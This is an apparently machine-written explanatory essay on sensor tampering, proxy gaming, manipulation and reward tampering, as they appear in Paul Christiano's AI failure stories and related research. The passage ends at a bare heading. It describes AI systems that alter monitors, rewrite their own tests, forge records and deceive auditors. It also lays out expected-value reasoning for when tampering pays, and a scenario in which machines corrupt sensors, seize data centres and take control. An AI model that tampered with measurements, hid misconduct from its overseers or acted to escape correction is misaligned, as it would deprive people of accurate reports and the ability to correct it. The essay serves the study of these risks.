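# Sensor tampering and corrupted measurements in AI failure stories

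## How a measurement can look good while the world gets worse

People who run anything large can rarely observe what they care about directly, so they use a proxy they can measure, such as test scores for learning, profits for the health of a firm, or pollution readings for air quality. Measurement corruption occurs whenever a proxy comes to look good while the thing it stands for fails to improve or gets worse. This matters in AI safety because developers train AI systems largely by rewarding good measurements. Several well-known stories of how AI could go wrong involve measurement corruption, including Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" and Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account of an imaginary model called Alex.

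In a hypothetical city, the council puts an AI system in charge of air quality. The system can set traffic signals, impose limits on factories and service the pollution monitors, and the council judges it only by the monitors' readings. Three plans would bring the readings down to the target. Cutting emissions would take 100 units of money and effort, routing traffic away from the streets with monitors would take 10, and altering the monitors to show lower figures would take 1. If reaching the target is worth 200 units, the plans net 100, 190 and 199, so a system searching for the highest net score would alter the monitors.

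The search maximises m(a) − c(a), where m(a) is the value of the reading that plan a produces and c(a) is the plan's cost. The formula does not include the true state of the air. Since m is the same for all three plans, the search picks the one with the lowest cost, which requires no malice or wish to deceive. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the general condition: if tampering with sensors is easier than reaching the goal, people who select actions for good-looking results may end up with powerful systems that corrupt the measurements.

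The search also has to be capable enough to find the plan to alter the monitors. ARC thinks it is much easier to protect sensors against randomly generated actions than against a powerful AI, so a weak system might never find the monitors' settings. The council can also change the costs, but penalizing only one shortcut isn't enough. If inspections add an expected penalty of 20 to altering the monitors, that plan costs 21, so the search picks the traffic plan, which costs 10, and the city's air is no cleaner. The search will choose to cut emissions only once both shortcuts cost more than 100.

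Human officials have also tampered with sensors to get better readings. In 2016 the head of a district monitoring unit in Xi'an, in northwest China, stuffed cotton padding into air samplers. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that he told the court his bureau's director had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Taken literally, this was an order to lower the readings, which are only a proxy for the pollution itself.

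### Four links that can break

The air across the city affects the air at the monitors, which produce a reading. People look at the reading and give a verdict, which determines the reward that goes into the AI system's training records. Each kind of corruption breaks a different link in this chain.

| What the system does | Air across the city | Air at the monitors | Reading | People's verdict | Recorded reward |
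|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts emissions | better | better | good | good | high |
| Routes traffic away from the monitors (proxy gaming) | no better | better | good | good | high |
| Alters the monitors (measurement tampering) | no better | no better | good | good | high |
| Misleads the officials (manipulation) | no better | no better | bad | good | high |
| Rewrites the stored score (reward tampering) | no better | no better | bad | bad | high |

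Proxy gaming leaves the instrument intact. The monitor's readings are accurate for its own street, but a resident with a hand-held sensor one street over would find what the monitor misses. The same problem occurs in Boat Race, a small computer game that rewards an agent for stepping onto arrow tiles around a track, on the assumption that the agent is completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on the game, and the models settled into stepping on and off a single tile. The two larger models earned about 22 points of visible reward, while their hidden score for real laps, which can reach about 50, ended near zero.

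Measurement tampering makes the reading itself false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for cases where a system subverts several measurements at once to make the outcome look good. In its everyday example, a coding model is rewarded based on unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, and it forces the tests to pass without doing the task. In an older toy version from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test games, an agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make every plant look watered by stepping into a bucket. When Çağatan and Zhao gave this game to current language models without further training, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on the hidden one. That gap is consistent with the model using the bucket, but another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct,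 scored 5.01 on both. The prompts also never mentioned what the game was for, so the gap is weak evidence about a model that knows its job is to water tomatoes.

Manipulation targets the people who read the measurements. The monitors show bad air, but the system persuades the council that the weather is to blame or that the figures are about to improve. Roger and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about an AI with a profit target. In one, the AI forges the bank's website and sends the auditor a deceptive email so that he will trust it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) described a range from mild flattery of the human judges, to code written to disrupt their tests, to elaborate false logs.

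Reward tampering can leave everyone correctly informed. The council can see bad readings and give a bad mark while the file that feeds the training process holds a perfect one. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term for both changing the program that computes reward and interfering with the human feedback that shapes it. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to set its reward permanently to the maximum. Something close to this already happens in software. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models had raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

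### Where the borders blur

In November 2025, videos from Delhi showed trucks spraying water right outside the air monitoring stations at Anand Vihar. Business Today's *Delhi Pollution Row* (2025) reported that the opposition called this manipulation of the readings, while the governing party called it dust control. Both descriptions can fit the same truck, because dust control shades into manipulation depending on where the water goes. Spraying the whole district cleans some air, spraying only beside the monitors games the proxy, and spraying into the sampler's inlet is tampering.

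Formal definitions have the same difficulty. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input to its reward when it changes the relationship between its observations and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range the designers intended. An agent changes this relationship harmlessly when it turns its head, but breaks it by holding a picture in front of the camera, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. The traffic plan in the invented city might also count as tampering under this definition, since the council put up its monitors on the assumption that traffic near them was typical. The paper's terms also overlap, because it excludes gaming from reward tampering but later calls tampering with the reward's inputs a type of gaming.

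In software, the instrument and the reward are even harder to tell apart. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) associates measurement tampering mainly with systems that act in the physical world, and reward tampering with systems such as coding assistants. Yet the standard example of measurement tampering is a coding model that rewrites its tests. If passing those tests is the reward, the same edit tampers with both the measurement and the reward. False logs are also hard to classify, because a log's only use is to inform whoever reads it later. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts rewritten tests, tampered rewards, doctored logs and tricks with camera angles into a single class.

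The separate names are still useful because the problems have different remedies. Monitors on more streets would defeat the traffic plan but wouldn't prevent a score file from being rewritten. Restricting access to the score file could prevent that, but it wouldn't help a council that believes whatever the system tells it.

### Training on results

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, is a loop. The system proposes an action, someone or something carries it out, and the result is measured and turned into a score. A training program then adjusts the system's internal settings to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues describe three current sources for that score: a model that predicts which answers people would prefer, another AI acting as judge, and automatic checkers such as unit tests. All of them reduce many qualities to one number, so very different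 behaviours can get the same score. A flawed judge may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, just as the three plans for the city's air produce the same reading.

The costs of 100, 10 and 1 in the example stand in for how readily training comes across a plan and how reliably that plan then earns reward. *MONA* (2025) demonstrates this in a small grid where the agent is supposed to push a single box into a hole while a camera keeps count. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later reproduction, explains that the agent can score twice when the camera is blocked. The grid is tiny, and one of the training methods works through its possible states, so the result confirms that training can find and favour a plan to tamper with a sensor, but it doesn't show how often large models would find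 such a plan in a real city.

All this concerns outcome-based training, which scores how good the measured results of an action look, not the action itself. The alternative is to judge the process. Ought, a research organisation, favoured this approach, and its *The spectrum* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. A council that judged process would read the AI system's plan before approving it, and would reject a proposal to recalibrate every monitor to read lower.

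Judging an AI system's process requires people who can follow it, and Christiano argues that they will be less and less able to. As AI systems acquire more expertise in a domain than any human has, and make decisions faster than anyone can review them, the practical course is to do what the system proposes and see what happens. He compares this to breeding, where someone selecting an organism looks at how well it does and ignores how it makes decisions. Performance is another reason to judge by results. Ought concedes that training a whole system end to end on results can almost always beat a carefully structured one on any single metric.

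How much is lost by judging only outcomes depends on the domain. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison in language models, predicts that the two kinds of feedback will agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, presumably because a bad step there tends to spoil the answer. With city air, however, a bad plan can produce a perfect reading. Ought claims that if compromising sensors or corrupting institutions is the easier way to get a high evaluation, it will eventually happen. That seems too strong for systems whose search is limited or whose shortcuts people can close in time. Much of the disagreement about the stories is over how many systems those exceptions cover.

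### What to ask of a failure story

A failure story follows one chain of events from ordinary AI development to disaster, in enough detail for a reader to test each step and judge whether the chain is coherent. It is not a forecast, and a coherent story can still be improbable. Christiano called the scenario in his talk the single most likely route to catastrophe he saw, but added that it was not the only one and that removing almost any element would still leave some risk. So a reader who finds a weak link learns more about that story than about the danger in general. Christiano also thought that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably come in advance.

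Five questions bring out what each story assumes.

1. What do people measure? In the invented city it is the air at a few fixed points, and the whole difficulty starts from the distance between that and what residents breathe.

2. Who builds and runs the instruments? Chinese cities ran their own air monitors until 2016, when the central government handed them to six outside firms to stop local interference. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the chance of a city having given other business to its assigned firm then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts the monitors reported cleaner air, while satellite measurements showed no change. The satellites served as an independent check, a way of learning the true outcome that lay outside the control of those under judgement. The evidence for collusion is indirect and the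 satellite data are much less precise than ground stations, but without them the improvement would have looked real.

3. Can people judge the actions, or only the results? Anyone who opens a sampler and finds cotton in it knows what has happened. A plan that retimes thousands of traffic signals may be beyond any official to assess, even with every setting in front of him.

4. How long does a false reading take to come to light? In Xi'an it took about a month. A summary of the court case on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, gives the pattern that exposed the fraud: on one evening in March the rigged station's figure for coarse particles fell by 41% in three hours, while nearby stations rose by an average of 14%. The officials did not control those neighbouring stations. The AI system in the example services every monitor in the city, and could make them all agree.

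5. Can people still act once they know? The Chinese ministry had already published the distorted figures and used them to rank 74 cities, and two of the culprits went back to delete surveillance footage. But the police arrested them, and a court sent five people to prison. The darkest of the AI stories end in takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control which people can no longer reverse, and there the discovery comes too late to be of any use.

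## Christiano's 2019 story: chasing what can be measured

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted the essay *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. He was trying to replace the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everybody. In Part I, machine learning makes society very good at reaching goals that people can measure, and people slowly lose the ability to steer toward anything else. In Part II, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves. Both parts assume that AI spreads through the economy over years, and that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want.

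### How the proxies come apart

Part I opens with a voter called Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several pitches and keep the one that works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for the pitch most likely to succeed. Both methods need only a result that can be counted quickly. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder. The result may take decades to appear and nobody can rerun the election, so the helper has to understand how Alice's policies would work. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making someone richer on paper and giving them more control over real resources.

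Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano argued that machine learning widens the gap between these goals and others, because it can search through far more strategies than a person could but needs a score to rank them. At present, people also steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. If that kind of reasoning improves slowly while reasoning honed by trial and error improves fast, organisations that rely on trial and error will outcompete others more often, and their measurable goals will shape more of what happens.

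People will try to use this power by choosing proxies for what they care about, and at first the proxies will work. A company that maximises profit mostly has to make things customers want. With a much stronger search, it finds that manipulating customers and capturing regulators are more profitable. Its investors grow richer and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Politicians pass laws that appear to solve problems, and eventually the most effective way to keep up the appearance is to damage the public's ability to notice problems.

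In Christiano's policing example, the police want a safe city, and they track complaints and residents' reported sense of security. An AI system working to improve both figures may begin by helping detectives solve burglaries. But complaints also fall if complaining is difficult or frightening, and residents feel safer if they never hear about the cases the police got wrong. Christiano expected a force driven by these figures to end up creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Both figures would look good whether or not crime had fallen.

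This can happen even if every sensor works. The police count every complaint they receive, but they receive fewer. The survey accurately records how safe people feel, but they feel safe because someone has misled them. Most of the example is therefore proxy gaming and manipulation. Hiding records of failure comes closer to measurement tampering, but the story would work without it. In Christiano's 2021 story, by contrast, machines physically attack the sensors.

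*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes a related problem that involved no AI. New York's police used CompStat, a system that tracked crime and police activity and fed into officers' pay and promotion. Officers responded by under-reporting and misreporting crime. One year the official figures showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough.

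For a while, people can repair proxies that go wrong. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson imagined a system that lowers reported crime by making the report forms longer. People would soon notice and forbid the trick. The system would have to go through many such failures and patches before it found a method that people missed. Hobson found this somewhat reassuring because each public outcry would slow the spread of the technology.

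But patching also removes only the tricks people can see and leaves the others. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten of the policies that suppress complaints without cutting crime. If a department considers ten such policies and ten that do cut crime, one of the eleven that pass will be bad. A machine search might find 10,000 policies that lower complaints, of which only 100 cut crime, since there are probably more ways to discourage a complaint than to prevent a burglary. The same reviewers would then pass 990 bad policies along with the 100 good ones. They would have to catch 99.9% of the bad ones to get back to one in eleven. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on bad policies outnumbering good ones as the search widens.

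In Christiano's story, the reviewers eventually can't keep up, because society has become too complex for unaided people to work out which repairs it needs. So they hand the repair work to optimization as well. That requires a score for good repairs, which is again something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. By then, millions of systems pursuing simple goals also resist any large reform. For instance, a policing system that depends on a low complaint count would be worse off under any reform that made complaining easier.

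### What people can still tell

Christiano thought people might never generally agree that things have gone wrong. In his story, much of the public has a vague sense that something is off, and populist movements may push for reform, but their efforts are mostly badly aimed. A few states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether the situation is bad at all. For some time everyone really is getting richer, and one of the AI systems' goals is to make society look prosperous. The forces taking control away from people look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

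The story therefore assumes that people sense a problem but can't demonstrate it or use that sense to guide decisions. This is more modest than assuming that everyone is fooled, but it is harder to test and needs more argument than the essay provides. In the early stages, a city could still expose suppressed complaints by asking a random sample of residents whether anyone had robbed them that year. The story needs a later stage in which residents' answers have also become a target for manipulation, or in which so many institutions have drifted that no one can say which gaps matter. Christiano asserted that complexity would cause this but didn't show how quickly or how completely.

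Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that he somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. The example of Bob suggests that whether AI can help people see through bad proxies depends on how developers judge its help. If they train an adviser on whether people find its advice convincing, it may learn to persuade them, which is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true.

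Part II describes systems that want influence for their own purposes. Unlike the systems in Part I, which pursue the measures people gave them, these score well as a way to gain trust and influence. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, so it can favour these systems. They behave usefully until a point, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack, when society could not recover if many of them failed together. Then they stop cooperating. Christiano saw no clear line between the two failures, because a system pursuing a proxy that has broken down completely can look much like one that was never pursuing the proxy.

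### Has this not always happened?

Late in 2019 a LessWrong user called Grue_Slinky raised three objections to Part I in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, without claiming that any was decisive. The first was that people typically apply a new method too widely, notice where it fails, and stop. Grue_Slinky's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet, and the computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He eventually settled for a common-sense diet.

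Readers replied that Dantzig could look at the menu before eating anything, whereas people have to let a modern AI system act in the world to find out what it does, and that its mistakes are subtler. One of them added that Part I concerns an unprecedented economy in which AI is responsible for perhaps more than 90% of activity. The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that falling complaints and contented residents look exactly like success. Common sense therefore can't serve as an independent check, as it did for Dantzig when he saw vinegar by the gallon on his menu.

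Grue_Slinky's second objection was that companies had already deployed a great deal of machine learning, yet nothing like Part I had appeared. One reply was that AI still had only a minor economic effect, and that biased algorithms were an early sign, since nobody knew how to measure fairness. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that the algorithms choosing posts on social media have made users' politics more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. That would be a striking early case, but the replies included no measurements to support it. Better evidence has since come from software, where METR found leading models rewriting the tests that scored them. This supports the opening steps of the story, but evaluators caught the behaviour, and the story depends on what happens once they can't.

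The third objection is that measurability may matter no more than machine learning's other weaknesses. In 2019 it was also bad at learning causes and needed enormous datasets, and either weakness could be the basis of a disaster story. A reader answered that progress would probably remove those weaknesses, while getting systems to do what people mean instead of what they measure was the problem most likely to remain unsolved. Tobias Baumann made a similar objection in a comment on the original essay, arguing that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not prefer easy-to-measure goals, but he was describing methods that try many things and do more of what works. He thought that overcoming that preference would in some sense require solving alignment.

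Since 2019, preference models and AI judges have let developers score qualities such as kindness or good prose, but the score still measures only how an answer looks to the judge.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised the opposite objection. He asked whether Part I was a prediction or a description of what was already happening to society, with or without machine learning. If he was right, the mechanism is real and AI mainly makes it worse, so the debate should be about how much worse, and whether institutions that have coped imperfectly so far would still cope.

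### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on machines doesn't meet this test, nor does a temporary loss of control, so a society that chases bad proxies for thirty years and then recovers has only suffered a setback. Christiano says little in his essay about why recovery should be impossible, and Clarke tried to supply an explanation.

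Some of Clarke's reasons explain only why a response would be delayed. A police chief may know that a predictive system produces unjust results, but dropping it could raise the reported crime rate and end his career. Executives who profit from the systems will lobby against restrictions. People who think all is well can cite rising figures, and their opponents have little to cite beyond their own unease.

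Delay might become permanent for two further reasons. First, people could come to depend on AI. If it does the work of doctors and lawyers, countries will probably close most of their medical and law schools, and after a generation few people could take the work back. Second, the systems themselves might resist reform, in ways that depend on their scope. Clarke imagined a police system whose only goal is to minimise complaints before the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who agreed not to complain, but it would have no reason to launch a long propaganda campaign. A more general system could divide a reform movement, or cut funding for research into AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals.

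Clarke's most detailed precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes traded land for British guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to, because tribes with guns devastated those without. Trade initially made Māori better off, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they held much of the influence over the country's future. Shah found the analogy surprisingly good. It shows how a series of individually sensible bargains can end in an irreversible loss. But the British were a rival group with their own aims, so the case resembles Part II at least as much as Part I, and the reason Māori lost their land was not that a misleading statistic hid the loss from them.

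Christiano later put more emphasis on Part II. In a remark that another reader quoted under the essay, he called misaligned power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". On that view, people lose control because of bad proxies and never regain it because AI systems act to keep it. Part I alone is then a weaker argument for irreversible disaster than it first appears, though it is still an argument for serious and lasting harm.

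It is also unclear how bad the final state would be. Clarke listed possibilities ranging from slow extinction, to lives spent in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds, to fairly good lives in which human values are one influence among many. He thought Christiano had in mind something near the milder end, where people are richer than today but hold only a small share of control over the future.

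### Whether the cameras still show the truth

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, complained in the comments that the essay's phrasing hid how its stories end. Readers, including a journalist at Vox, had come away thinking that no robot armies seize control. Christiano agreed that such armies matter in Part II, but said they were not a short-term concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably train systems to take actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. When things went wrong, those videos would "still look fine". To see the problem, people would have to understand facts too complicated for humans to comprehend, and checking whether robots were killing anyone would not reveal it.

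Shulman responded by citing Christiano's earlier writing, which described an AI system that is rewarded for good-looking observations and takes control of what reaches its sensors, because controlling a camera feed is much easier than controlling the world. Shulman asked why the videos in Part I would be accurate. Christiano replied that he had been describing an unsolved problem, and that he expected people to solve enough of it. His median forecast was that they would avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he still expected them to avoid overt failures such as compromised sensors for a long time, because most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages where there are visible hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognise those hints and give the behaviour a low score. He thought this defence would eventually fail, but quite late.

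Part I thus depends on people still being able to verify simple facts with a camera, but not complicated ones. Shulman doubted that such a world could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, unless they had lost the power to undo it, in which case they would soon lose nearly everything else. Another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that this rescue works most plausibly if people can check the alignment solutions the AI proposes, in which case supervising AI was never the hard part. Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading about timing, since an onlooker might see the whole period pass in a year or so before a takeover.

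Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes frequently on AI risk, worried that a single vivid story would make readers forget the other dangers, and offered five more. One was AI-powered persuasion so effective that it leaves everyone effectively insane. Christiano considered this separate from the problem of intent alignment. Wei Dai thought it looked like an extreme case of getting what can be measured. He seems right, since the first example of an easily measured goal in Christiano's essay is persuading a voter.

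### Losing influence when the measures are honest

Jan Kulveit, another reader in 2019, was cautiously hopeful about Part I. He suggested that human values might themselves combine easily measured goals with complex models of the world, in which case proxies could capture much of what people care about. Six years later he co-wrote a paper about another way people could lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States rely on citizens' work and taxes, and firms rely on employees and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, this dependence weakens, and so do the formal controls of voting and consumer choice.

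In the paper's account, people lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI produces more of the culture they consume, and governments come to run efficiently without needing public participation. Every statistic could be accurate throughout. People could still be wrongly reassured by accurate figures showing economic growth, because output doesn't measure who decides what the economy is for. A truthful crime survey would give reformers something to act on in Christiano's policing example, but here people could know exactly what was happening and lack the bargaining power to change it.

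On this view, aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its operators told it to. Mowshowitz, who had wondered in 2019 whether Part I was already under way, welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and wrote that he knew of no good solution.

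*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) contains the most detailed reply. It argues that even if wages disappear, some people will still own capital, which superhuman AI could invest for them. Governments could tax the income AI systems earned, and people with money would keep their influence over culture as its customers. The likely result is extreme inequality, with power concentrated in a few owners and officials. The author sees no clear reason why those few would let competition strip them of control while truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate comes from what the author calls very rough notes. The argument about ownership is serious, though it offers little reassurance to the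 majority, who own no significant capital.

The same essay questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since a well-aligned system might serve people better than they serve themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise separates control over AI from control over outcomes, and describes how people might keep the things they care about without directing AI systems. The quality of measurement would still matter then, because people who no longer direct the systems need some way to learn whether they are still getting what they want.

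In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the decline but none that would slow it. People in their scenario slide toward disaster without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička thinks history makes implausible, because groups organise and fight over new technology. The objection applies less to Christiano, who thought populist movements might push hard for reform but that their efforts would generally be badly aimed, largely because of the corrupted measures.

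*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also repeats Shulman's doubt about half-aligned worlds. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years during the decline, so they would probably either make steady progress or prove too misaligned to make much. But the author then tries to build the most convincing version of the threat, and finds it stronger than expected. In that version, customers prefer AI products that don't tell them unwelcome things about the future, and companies compete to supply them. The products become more accurate where users can check the answers, but they keep playing down long-term risks, which users can't check.

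## Christiano's 2021 story: better sensors until machines build the sensors

In April 2021 Christiano posted "Another (outer) alignment failure story" on LessWrong. In this story the cameras do stop showing the truth. The people are more careful than those in Part I of his 2019 essay. They catch the early frauds, penalize them and build better ways of catching the next ones, which works for years. In the end machines take control of the sensors, and people are either dead or powerless.

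### From good-looking designs to good-looking results

The story opens during an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, write code, and invest based on forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. Power plants and chip plants go up faster than ever. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and commanders expect automated systems to direct the drones in battle because people would be too slow. The people in charge still roughly understand what is happening.

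People lose that understanding as things speed up. Developers used to train systems to propose factory designs that looked good to engineers, but the engineers no longer know why one robot design beats another, or how much less robust a cheaper one is. Investors can't assess an argument that depends on a strange forecast of electricity prices. So people judge by results. They know that a company pays its shareholders, that customers like its products, and that their own cities survive the war games.

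Outcome-based training soon produces frauds. A financial adviser trained to increase the number in a client's account puts the money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications from the city indicate that all is well. These are all cases of measurement tampering, because the balance, the audit and the messages are false.

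People fix all three. They stop training advisers on the account balance alone, and add a large penalty if an investment later turns out to be a fraud. When someone corrects an audit, they train on the corrected figures and penalize the factory. They check on the city with satellites as well as messages. Then they audit the auditors. If anyone threatens an auditor, the office cameras or the email records will show it, and if anyone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it.

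Meanwhile, the economy grows stranger. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Academics study machines designed by AI much as biologists study organisms. Chief executives mainly decide what to delegate, and they need talking points from AI assistants to discuss their own companies. People could still shut everything down and let experts work out what the new factories do, but a country that did so alone would fall behind militarily, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of how that would happen. Many people are scared, even as they move into beautiful new homes.

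Then drones become able to do harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person. Every city needs automated defences, because drones would otherwise come to steal, kidnap and extort. It never gets quite that bad, because people foresee the danger and work hard to prevent it. New regulations eventually make attacks easier to trace, with more cameras and elaborate bookkeeping, so that someone is always held responsible when a drone does harm. Machines build and maintain this system. People don't understand how it works, but they can tell that they are fairly safe. They judge international treaties the same way, by the fact that no one is dying. One reader asked how people could tell even that no one is dying, since most already depend on the news for what happens elsewhere.

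For a time, AI watchdogs can explain to people why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. But a model trained to look for frightening stories will always find some, and people gradually lose the ability to tell real ones from bogus ones. When people investigate, some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand. Inspectors take a factory apart and find huge numbers of components whose purpose they can't work out, so they don't know whether it makes widgets or weapons.

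The systems for detecting problems finally break down without any report showing it. AI systems plant security holes in sensors and disrupt communications. Machines destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news for ever, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano guessed in a comment that either people would then die as a side effect of the seizure, or the AI systems would use a negligible share of their resources to keep people alive and happy, but without power.

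Another reader thought the story would read much the same if "complex financial product" replaced AI, and compared it with the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The two are similar, and in both, experts admit that they don't fully understand what they are selling. But the losses in the financial crisis eventually appeared in accounts that people could check, and Christiano's ending requires that this never happen.

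### Why the repairs work, and why they stop working

Christiano gives no figures, but a simple condition captures the logic of his repairs. Tampering pays when

gain > chance of later discovery × penalty.

Suppose tampering gains a system 10 units of reward and the penalty for being caught is 1,000. If people have a 20% chance of discovering the fraud later, the expected penalty is 200, and training will steer the system away from tampering. At a 1% chance of discovery, the expected penalty equals the gain. At 0.5%, the expected penalty is only 5, so tampering yields a net gain of 5.

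Before the first repair, the financial adviser faced no penalty, because training considered only the balance on the statement. The repair adds a penalty by counting later discoveries. It works because clients eventually want their money, and the adviser can't pay them all from an empty fund. The repair to the audits works the same way, as long as a later auditor gets the figures right. Satellites instead make discovery more likely, since anyone faking the city's safety must also fake their images. All of these repairs rely on independent checks, which are plentiful in the early years.

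Tampering is less likely to be discovered once machines build the checks. The system that installs cameras and the system that audits it are both rewarded when nobody reports a problem. Christiano explained in the comments that the machines building the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses, which intruders can later exploit if they keep everything looking fine. The network can therefore gain sensors every year while losing independent checks, since adding cameras doesn't fix a weakness they all share.

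Larger penalties can deter every small fraud but still fail to deter a complete takeover. Raising the penalty to 100,000 would deter tampering even if the chance of discovery were as low as 0.01%, but no penalty works if discovery is impossible. Someone who discovers the fraud must also be able to enter the penalty in the training records. Other people can still do this if a system bribes one auditor, but nobody can if AI systems seize every sensor and data centre together. The false records can then supply perfect scores indefinitely.

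However, a system that expected an enormous gain might gamble long before success was certain. If seizing the sensors were worth 10,000 units and a failed attempt lost 1,000, the attempt would be worthwhile on average even with a 90% chance of failure. Most such attempts would fail, giving people a dramatic warning. Christiano answers that any attempt likely to end in a visible disaster would show up in the forecasts, and people would prevent it. The quiet ending therefore depends on forecasts that remain accurate about everything except the final seizure.

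Penalties can also train the wrong behaviour. In his later talk, Christiano described a system that wrecks a server and receives a low reward. Training might then produce a system that avoids such behaviour, or one that makes sure nobody flags it. Both would avoid the penalty, and he thought it unclear which one training would produce. He called this risk overfitting to the problems that people can correct. If every small offence is penalised, a system may learn that misconduct is worthwhile only when it is too large for people to reverse.

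People also can't just ask AI to invent better sensors. To train a system to do that, they need to score sensors using things they can already measure. A new camera that agrees with the old cameras scores well even if someone has corrupted all of them. In the story, experts looking back conclude that the only real improvements came from people who anticipated a new kind of problem by thinking about it. That was always slow, and by the end it is hopelessly slow compared with the automated economy.

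The story needs many systems to fail together, since in a world full of AI all the others would oppose a single rogue. The talk compares this to a revolt or a coup. While people are in control, each system does best by behaving, because the others would crush it if it didn't. If enough of them expect the rest to revolt, each does best by joining. A war or some other shock could start the change, and the first defections would make further ones more attractive. Christiano had been less definite in the comments on the 2021 story. He didn't think the AI systems were all on one side and had no strong view on whether they would coordinate explicitly, but he thought many of them would prefer outcomes in which people are deluded. When one commenter asked why no rival AI inspector would profit from exposing the plot, he replied that the plot must involve plans that don't look clearly bad to people,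 even after someone has pointed out all the catches.

Some readers doubted that people would lose track of the machinery so completely. One said that technology is already very complicated, yet someone understands each layer, and reports would still show how much performance a design gives for its cost. Another thought that an AI system would struggle to hide a machine gun in a car's steering wheel, especially if it had to order the parts from independent suppliers. Christiano agreed that this was the key question. But he said that reports about outcomes were exactly the kind of understanding that worried him, because using them to reduce near misses may turn those near misses into full catastrophes. The steering wheel objection is good for products that people can take apart and recognise, but weaker for a factory that supplies only other factories.

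### An outer alignment failure

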